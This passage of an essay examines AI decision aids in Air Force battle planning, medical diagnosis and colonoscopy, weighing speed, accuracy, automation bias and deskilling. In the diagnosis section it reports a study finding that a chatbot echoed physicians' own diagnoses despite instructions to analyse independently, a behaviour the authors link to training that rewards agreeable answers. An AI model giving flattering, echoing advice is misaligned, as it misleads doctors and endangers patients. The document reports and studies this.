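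Boyd's loop also helps explain why armed forces want speed. The side that completes the loop faster can act again before its opponent has responded, as Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* (2025) points out. The model in that title, which the Air Force began developing in 2022, breaks command and control into small parts. DefenseScoop counts 52 separate choices in it, and companies can write a tool for a single choice. The Air Force says it wants software that drafts plans like a staff officer, rather than software that orders the use of lethal force like a commander.

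### The first two rounds

In the first DASH round, in 2025, US and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with the new tools. Breaking Defense reported that, in the Air Force's initial analysis, the staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools, dealt with twice as many problems and had three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors about as often as people did. The staff always used the tools second, so practice on the first scenario may explain part of the improvement.

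In the second round, in July 2025, developers had to build tools that rank the available weapons systems for destroying an already identified target. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley described their accuracy as on par with people's. In one case, a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

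Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the wider programme, told reporters that staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software generated ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but Claude said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

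The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which kind of sensor suits the weather. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left developers too little time to include every factor, and expected later tools to do better, but said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check the plans and make the decision.

The two accounts are compatible, because software can match people's error rate and still produce far more bad plans. If 30 per cent of both human and machine plans are faulty, 200 human plans include 60 faulty ones and 6,000 machine plans include 1,800. Henley reported the error rate, while the general was thinking of the person who has to find the faulty plans.

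### Why the best tool scored 97 per cent and people 48

For the third round, in September 2025, the Air Force asked for complete courses of action for problems that included planning an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reported that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool.

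In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund cautioned against taking that gap at face value. The organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had one hour for problems that also involved other kinds of forces. One enlisted participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The real command networks and performance data are classified, so everyone worked with unfamiliar substitutes.

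People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company whose tool scored 97 per cent had first reformatted the data and guidance so that the tool could use them.

Part of the gap therefore comes from memory and preparation. Planners working in their own specialty with their usual data would probably score above 48 per cent, and a program given messy documents during a battle would probably score below 97. Henley also compares the best tool with typical human performance, and does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage.

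Weather played only a small part in this round, although the general had used it as an example of what the software missed. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves. The high score is therefore little evidence that developers had fixed that weakness. Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations (incorrect or irrelevant outputs), but that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

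### The 2026 rounds

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how developers linked three kinds of tool in May 2026. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third adds the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier the team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time.

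Sochia's team had gained a week's experience by then, and the developers had been adjusting the tools to suit the crews, so the speed-up doesn't measure the effect of the software alone. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, published in July, that early trends showed much faster decisions but the analysis was continuing.

Linking tools can also compound their mistakes. If each of the three is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. Omissions also carry forward: if the first tool never suggests jamming a radar, the other two will not include it in their plans.

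The Air Force held another round in July 2026. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, researchers compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, and software showed crews and developers how each trial had gone. The Air Force Research Laboratory also studied the demands on the battle managers. The organisers drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does, and set problems with no perfect answer. Henley reports no figures for speed or viability. A viability score would be less informative for such problems anyway, because two workable plans can put very different things at risk.

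### Who narrows thousands of plans to a few

The software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour, an average of 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to check them all.

The software therefore does most of the filtering. In the second round, tools ranked their solutions by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, and battle managers chose from the list. The tools often gave reasons for the ranking, which made battle managers more confident, but DefenseScoop doesn't report whether the reasons also helped them spot faulty plans.

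A battle manager prepares options for someone more senior, which Ohlund compares to a good staff officer packaging options for a general. The hope is that computers will consider every possible combination of forces, so that the right commander receives the "highest quality menu of decisions".

Both the software and a staff officer remove plans before the commander sees the list of options. Human staffs have always discarded plans too, but the commander could ask the planner why a route had been rejected. A battle manager who starts from a ranked list may not know that the route was ever an option.

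Commanders still choose among the final few plans and influence the ranking through their statement of intent, but someone has to turn that statement into scores. A commander may want both to protect aircrews and to finish before dawn, but the most cautious plan may be the slowest. Whoever decides how much each goal counts therefore partly decides which plans the commander will see.

Ranking can even move faulty plans to the top. If a program ignores clouds, it will rate an optical sensor that needs no escort above a radar that needs one, so on a cloudy day the plans that can't work may get the best scores. Decision analysts call a more general form of this problem the *optimiser's curse*. When scores are imperfect, the top option is likely to be one whose score is too high, especially when there are many options. The first few plans on a list could therefore be less reliable than the average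 plan. The published DASH percentages don't show whether this happened, because they don't separate top-ranked plans from the rest.

Showing one good plan of each kind, as GridOptions does, would make the list easier to check. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) addresses a similar problem for ground forces with a method that simulates alternatives during the operation and can show a commander early results while it searches for better ones. The paper leaves open how to group the results clearly and how the commander and system should interact.

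### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters value these systems for suggesting plans that staff would not have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, an RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft comes to mind automatically, but a satellite might be able to investigate without putting the aircraft in danger. Ohlund adds that exploring many courses of action keeps options open as the situation changes. Supporters also point out that software can reduce mistakes because it retains the information in the briefing.

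They also expect the tools to give people more time to think. Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of Ohlund's colleagues, says the tools free people for high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". The May round suggests the tools don't guarantee this. Sochia's team used the time saved to complete more taskings, so the time for each fell from about an hour to roughly ten minutes. Commanders who want their staff to think longer will have to accept fewer decisions per hour, which is difficult if they believe the faster side wins.

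*Stop Saying "AI"* collects the main criticisms of military decision-support systems. Some critics argue that the way a system frames a choice may undermine careful judgement. The systems may also strengthen automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's answer, and action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over waiting. Other critics fear more harm to civilians, weaker human control and a decline in strategic thinking. The paper also warns that criticisms of one type of system, such as software that selects people as targets, may not apply to another, such as a program that assigns tankers.

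The concern about framing applies to the second DASH round. A tool that ranks weapons for destroying a target presupposes that the target should be destroyed, so leaving it alone can't appear on the list. The first tool in the May chain recommends what to do about a target, so it could offer that option, but only if its developers included doing nothing as a possible action.

Critics also worry that staff will accept plans without checking them. Even if 97 per cent of plans are valid, a crew that accepts one unchecked plan for each of 20 problems has a 46 per cent chance of accepting at least one that won't work, assuming the errors are independent. Staff are more likely to skip the checks under time pressure. Experienced airline pilots tended to settle for a suggested route or airport even when they weren't in a hurry, and the DASH organisers deliberately kept battle managers under stress.

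Officers may also feel pressure from senior leaders. *Trust Cannot Be Coded* (Smith, 2026), an Air Force commentary, quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promising victory through "an AI-first warfighting force across all domains". But Vice President JD Vance warned graduating Air Force cadets in May 2026 not to "submit" to AI, according to *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (Stassis, 2026). To use AI without submitting to it, officers need enough time and knowledge to reject a bad plan.

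### Planners who no longer write the plans

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third round, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools as a good starting point, describing some of their plans as "about 80% solutions". Someone still has to supply the rest, which may be the hardest part. Repairing a draft gives an officer useful practice in finding faults, but the officer first has to know what a sound plan looks like, which today's battle managers learned by writing plans themselves.

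In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of buying the Air Force's battle-management systems, argued for keeping uses of AI narrow so that operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and can check the software's work. If that intuition comes from planning by hand, it could fade in people who stop planning that way, even if the tools stay narrow.

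In the third round, fewer than half of the options people wrote were valid, and the same people would have to judge the software's plans. Checking a plan is usually easier than writing one, but it can still be hard without the right knowledge. An officer who doesn't know a jammer's range won't notice that a plan places the jammer too far away.

Mucheberger's experience could support either side. The sergeant admitted lacking the training to make full use of other services' forces, and gave this as a reason for wanting the software. The software could let the Air Force put battle managers in charge of forces they don't understand. But Mucheberger also reported now thinking about space, naval and cyber options, so the exercise may have taught something that would last without the tool. Mohan, the captain who described how slow planning can be, said after the second round that working with software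 can improve performance "without losing operator judgment". These impressions come from a two-week event, which is too short to show what happens to judgement over years.

Proposals for training mostly concern working with AI. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, describes a report by the research organisation RAND that recommends certificates in AI and advanced technology that people can accumulate over time. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with software agents. Such training could help officers question a tool's output, but it would not by itself teach them to plan without one.

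Wargames could give them that practice. The Air Force wants software agents that can play against people or alongside them. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Eliahu Niewood, a senior Air Force official, says the tools for exploring courses of action work equally well for the simulated enemy, and the service plans to use them on both sides. A staff that writes its own plan and tests it against a software opponent could get far more practice and feedback than exercises now allow. If software also writes the staff's plans, its members will mainly practise choosing between them.

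None of the DASH accounts cited here reports a test of how well people planned unaided after using the tools. The rounds would suit such a test because crews already start with a baseline run. Organisers could add a final run on a new scenario with the tools switched off, and compare the results with those of a crew that had always planned by hand. Two weeks is too short for an experienced planner to lose much skill, so the Air Force, like TenneT, would have to repeat the test over several years and include new recruits. The results would matter in a war, because an enemy that can jam or hack the network could force staff to plan without the tools.

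## Doctors who are given a list of possible diagnoses

A doctor who sees a new patient has to think of possible explanations for the symptoms before testing any of them. The list of these explanations, usually with the most likely first, is called a *differential diagnosis*. For a traveller with chest pain and shortness of breath the day after a long flight, it might include a pulled muscle, pneumonia, a heart attack and a blood clot in the lung.

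A program's list of possible diagnoses is an option set. Several grid plans or courses of action may work equally well, but a diagnosis is right or wrong, and later tests often show which. The most likely condition also isn't always the one to check first. A doctor may rule out a blood clot before considering a muscle problem, because an untreated clot can kill. Doctors will order the scan that would find the clot only if someone thinks of it.

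### From disease profiles to language models

Programs have produced lists of possible diagnoses for about fifty years. INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, stored a profile of findings, such as fever, for each of several hundred diseases. The profile recorded how strongly each finding suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. The program added points for findings the patient had, subtracted points for expected findings that were absent, and ranked the diseases by score. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital introduced in the 1980s, also turned a patient's findings into a ranked list for the doctor to consider.

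Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two programs of this kind in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation*. One was a successor to INTERNIST-1. The 216 participants were medical faculty, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and students. Each worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with a program. Participants listed the right diagnosis among their possibilities in 39.5 per cent of cases before using the program and 45.4 per cent afterwards, and students improved the most. Some of this small improvement may have come from looking at each case twice.

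### Twenty physicians and 302 puzzles

Language models can read a patient's history as a doctor would write it. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested one called AMIE on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes the histories of real patients as diagnostic puzzles. Google had trained AMIE further on medical questions, conversations and records.

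The twenty participants were American specialists in internal medicine with a median of nine years' experience. Two of them read each case, and both first listed between three and ten diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and reference works, while the other could use those and AMIE. Specialists who knew the answer then graded all the lists without being told who or what had produced them.

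| Who made the list | Right diagnosis anywhere on it | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Physicians with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

This study is more informative than the 1999 trial because its search condition measures how much physicians gain from a second look with ordinary references. The table slightly understates AMIE's advantage because, by chance, the physicians' unaided lists were weaker in the cases where they later used AMIE. About 31 per cent of those lists contained the right diagnosis, compared with 36 per cent in the search cases. From these starting points, the gain was about 20 percentage points with AMIE and 8 with search. Revising a list took just over seven minutes in both conditions.

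The last column, however, shows that physicians who used AMIE put the right diagnosis first barely more often than those who used search. Nearly all of AMIE's benefit over search was in getting the right diagnosis onto the list. When it was there, the physicians and AMIE each ranked it first about half the time. Unlike the wildfire players, these physicians showed no sign of choosing better among the candidates than the AI did.

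The scoring also favours long lists, because a list counts as a success if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on it. When physicians used AMIE, their average list grew from about six diagnoses to between seven and eight. On a hospital ward, each extra diagnosis may mean another test. The length of AMIE's own lists doesn't explain its lead over the physicians, though, because it scored about the same when the researchers counted only as many of its diagnoses as the physicians had given.

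### How a doctor can do worse than the list

Physicians would have scored about 59 per cent instead of 52 if they had simply copied AMIE's list. According to the published counts, about 94 of the 302 unaided lists in the AMIE cases already contained the right diagnosis. AMIE's own lists contained it in 177 cases, so AMIE must have offered it in at least 83 cases where the physician had missed it. Physicians added it in 73 cases, so they left out AMIE's correct diagnosis in at least ten. The true number is probably higher, because AMIE is unlikely to have got all of the 94 right as well. This rough estimate assumes that the physicians saw much the same lists as the graders.

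McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the physicians and suggest several reasons. One is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer. Having physicians list diagnoses unaided first may have strengthened this tendency. Another is that physicians discarded AMIE's suggestions when they considered them wrong or irrelevant. Users of decision-support systems need to filter suggestions this way, but they will also discard some right answers. The study's cases probably made this worse, because the journal selects challenging cases and doctors have good reason to doubt unusual diagnoses in everyday practice.

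Several physicians noticed that their follow-up questions led AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support. They also wanted it to indicate when its answers were uncertain, so they would know how far to trust them.

Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average. The advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes showing radiologists the AI's advice only when they are unsure, but this would do little to help those who are confident and wrong.

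According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together did better than either alone less often than expected.

### Seeing the list before or after forming one's own

Giving doctors a capable chatbot does not guarantee better diagnoses. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned fifty physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients'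 care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases as the 2024 trial but redesigned the tool and varied when physicians saw its answer. The 70 physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose three next steps. The tool offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the tool at the start and could see its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, physicians answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers. The tool was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with theirs and criticise both.

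| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did better with the tool than physicians who used only ordinary references. The overall difference between the two orders was 3 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient (*p* = 0.026). That was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a planned main result.

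In the AI-second group, scores on those parts rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the tool and fell in 12. No group looked twice without AI, so some of the rise may reflect the second look at the case, as in the 1999 trial. The trial also can't show why these physicians gained more than those in 2024. The tool was different, a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, and only 8 per cent of the physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial.

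Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians who see the AI's answer first anchor on it, as an earlier radiology study found. Their transcripts showed that physicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though it had been told to analyse the case before considering them. When the tool had received a physician's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48 per cent of sampled cases. When it had not, its list included all three of another physician's diagnoses for the same case in only 3 per cent. Everett and colleagues link this behaviour to training that rewards models for answers people like. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) likewise reports that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse.

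A doctor who starts with a wrong idea may therefore see the tool repeat it in what looks like an independent second opinion. In the AI-second group, 97 per cent of physicians said that the tool's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list. Developers could avoid this problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers, and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to a list. The two opinions would then be independent, so any disagreement between them would be informative.

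Physicians did not mind going first, unlike participants in the experiments Miller cites. In the AI-second group, 98 per cent enjoyed using the tool and 95 per cent said they would use it in their daily work. But physicians who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually keen on it, and one hour is too short to show whether they would keep making the effort on a busy ward.

The two orders also give doctors different practice. AI-second requires them to produce their own diagnoses in every case, while AI-first lets them begin by evaluating the AI's. If the difference in performance is as small as the overall scores suggest, a teaching hospital could reasonably accept it for the sake of the practice. If the 8.9-point advantage on final diagnoses and next steps is real, the choice is harder, because patients would receive worse care so that doctors could get that practice.

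### When the suggestion is wrong

The tools in these trials were usually good. Other researchers have planted mistakes to see how doctors cope with bad advice.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale for the risk of cancer. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

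| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to accuracy, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have thought its trainees nearly as good as its senior staff. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a high error rate that might make radiologists suspicious of the product in practice.

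*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes another simulated study, with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong advice from AI made participants less accurate than they were without advice. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong advice, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Previous errors may not make doctors more careful. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review about diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, cites research in which the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted the next one.

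In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with recommendations from a language model. Half the physicians received the model's ordinary recommendations and scored about 85 per cent on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73 per cent. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, they lowered them by about 24 points there. All the physicians had completed training in the use of AI, so such training does not fully protect against errors in a model's advice.

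A list of possible diagnoses may do less harm than a single wrong answer, because a doctor can add a suggestion from it without giving up an idea of their own. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, physicians dropped a correct diagnosis from their own list about as often after using AMIE (11 cases) as after using web search (12 cases). The advantage of a list over a single answer is smaller when the doctor has to choose one condition to treat. It disappears if every item on the list is wrong but plausible, since the number of alternatives may make the doctor think that the possibilities have been thoroughly considered.

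### A panel of simulated doctors

AMIE produces its whole list at once from a finished case report. A real doctor starts with much less and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, works in this step-by-step way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how one language model plays five doctors, each with a different job:

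- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would best separate the leading conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be just as informative.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the requested tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

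After a structured debate, the panel agrees to ask a question, order a test or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. For the breathless traveller, Dr. Hypothesis might put pneumonia first. Dr. Challenger could point out that there is no fever, which would move the clot up the list. Dr. Test-Chooser might then propose a scan, and Dr. Stewardship might suggest a cheaper blood test that can show a clot is unlikely. The result would go back to Dr. Hypothesis for the next round.

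Having one role object is a sensible precaution against anchoring. But all five roles use the same underlying model, so they may share its gaps in knowledge, and their agreement is weaker evidence than that of five independently trained doctors. One version of the system runs several panels in parallel and has another panel give the final diagnosis. This can reduce random errors but not errors that every panel makes.

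An early version of Microsoft's diagnostic AI diagnosed 85 per cent of 304 difficult cases correctly, while 21 British and American generalists got 19.9 per cent right. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that the doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues.

The study published in *Science* in October 2026 made a fairer comparison. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also reports that the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent on more typical emergency cases. According to Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, physicians without references solved only 22 per cent of the hard cases. Textbooks and web searches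 therefore helped physicians considerably, but MAI-DxO still had a large lead.

These figures compare the system with doctors who did not use it, so they don't show how well a doctor would do with its help. The doctors were also generalists, and Park notes the objection that hospitals would normally refer such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The study used simulated cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is planning a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

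MAI-DxO did not present options to anyone in these tests either. It used a ranked list internally and then gave one diagnosis. A hospital could show doctors the list with Dr. Challenger's objections, which would come close to evaluative AI, or only the final answer, which would be recommendation-centric support. The 83 per cent figure doesn't show which would lead to better decisions. A hospital with a system this accurate would also have to ask whether doctors who overrule it help patients on average. In the trials above, physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

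### Who thinks of the diagnosis

A list that arrives early can affect which facts a doctor collects. A doctor who suspects a clot asks about recent flights and swollen legs. If the doctor doesn't ask and the flight is missing from the notes, a program that works from those notes may leave the clot off its list. The trials of AMIE and the redesigned chatbot did not test this, because their written cases already contained the relevant facts. Doctors who rely on such lists would still need to form their own hypotheses to know which facts to collect for the program.

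Some tools now offer suggestions during the conversation with the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial of one that listens to the consultation and suggests diagnoses. Such a tool could prompt the physician to ask about the flight, but it could also steer the rest of the conversation towards its first suggestion. The trial found a sign of overreliance.

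Trainees risk never-skilling, which means failing to develop a skill in the first place. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that trainees may generate fewer hypotheses of their own if they use a model as an answer engine. Much of the support for this is opinion papers and surveys, though the review also cites experimental evidence that structured help can improve immediate results while encouraging too much trust. The students in the 1999 trial gained most from a list, and the least experienced radiologists suffered most from wrong suggestions, so the people a list helps most are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

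The opposing view is that lists teach doctors, because a good list can include a disease they have forgotten or never encountered while they are seeing a patient who may have it. A dermatology trainee who sees Sézary syndrome, a rare blood cancer that reddens the skin, on a list for a stubborn rash may look it up and remember it next time. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, an earlier account of the AMIE study, that the physicians they interviewed considered learning and education the most appropriate use of the tool at that time. The researchers also suggested that it could help doctors in places with little specialist training.

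Some evidence for this comes from a related task. The review *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice* describes a study in which clinicians who used a program to estimate the risks of surgery gained knowledge and became better at judging those risks. The improvement counts as unaided learning only if they also judge new patients better without the program.

Whether a doctor learns from the program's list probably depends on how they use it. A trainee who writes their own list first, then sees that the program's list includes a blood clot they left out, gets practice and a correction, and can ask why they missed it. If they see the program's list first, they may recognise every condition on it and wrongly conclude that they would have thought of them all. In both cases, trainees also need to find out what the patient had, but emergency doctors often don't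 because the patient moves to another ward or goes home.

In the AMIE study, each physician wrote about thirty lists of possible diagnoses unaided, one at the start of every case, and then used AMIE in roughly half the cases. Comparing the early unaided lists with the later ones could show whether physicians were starting to think of more conditions or leaving more of the work to the tool. Thirty cases would reveal little about the effect of years of use. The closest measurement so far of what doctors can do without AI after months of regular use comes from colonoscopy, where the software marks suspicious spots on a screen and offers no list.

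## Endoscopists who worked without AI after getting used to it

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer if the doctor doesn't remove them. Small, flat ones are easy to miss. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one.

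The usual measure of skill at this task is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates protect their patients better against cancer. But the rate doesn't show how many adenomas a doctor missed, and it depends on how many patients have one, so a fair comparison needs similar groups of patients.

Detection software raises endoscopists' detection rate while it is on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 randomised trials. They wanted to know what happens to the same doctors' rate when the software is off.

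### Four Polish clinics before and after

Four clinics in Poland introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it switched on or off automatically according to the date. Doctors who were getting used to the software therefore regularly had to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies done during the roughly three months before the software was introduced with those done during the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to become familiar with the software.

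The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before the software | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). At those odds, a doctor who had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients would find them in about 21.5 per cent.

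The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk told the medical newspaper GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", according to Scimex.

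It is less clear that patients were worse off. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062). But these are rare, so the data are also compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison clinics without the software during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Among the patients, the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which should have raised the detection rate, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they grouped age only as under or over 60. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

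The number of procedures also rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed-up appointments to people on their waiting lists. Doctors may have been no busier overall, because these patients took the place of people coming for screening. But patients from a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they can't rule out that doctors hurried.

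Budzyń and colleagues mention *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 29.4 and 39.7 per cent, fell the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Regression to the mean could explain these larger falls. It would explain the overall fall only if the four clinics' combined rate that autumn had been unusually high by chance.

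The last column of the table gives another reason for caution. The detection rate was 25.3 per cent on the days the software was on, though software that usually raises detection should have lifted it well above 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive on all days and the software made up for only part of the loss. Or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both figures without any loss of skill. The study can't show which explanation is right.

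Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and apply it to earlier research. If using the software makes doctors worse on the days without it, trials that compare aided with unaided colonoscopies during the same months exaggerate its benefit. Such a trial here would show a gain of 3 points with the software, even though detection was higher before it was introduced.

The change was also surprisingly fast. The records contain an average of only about 39 aided colonoscopies per doctor, and these doctors had each done thousands without help. People rarely forget a skill that fast. If the software did cause the fall, it probably made doctors search less carefully rather than making them less able to recognise what they saw.

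### Less searching, or attention spent elsewhere

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that support this explanation. In one, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. In the other, people who read mammograms became worse at detecting cancers when they expected help from a computer. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

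In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the finding more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a task less when a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts. Endoscopists might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, including the blind spots. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

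Van de Sande and colleagues go too far in saying that the study shows such reallocation is already happening. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure where doctors looked or how much of the lining they exposed, and they found no improvement elsewhere to suggest that doctors had shifted their attention to something useful.

In another letter in the same issue, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov took the eye-movement experiment as a sign that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. They also raised the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish study did not count. These lesions are flat and hard to see, and they can also become cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss might be greater for such lesions. They described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

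### Later studies in Norway and Japan

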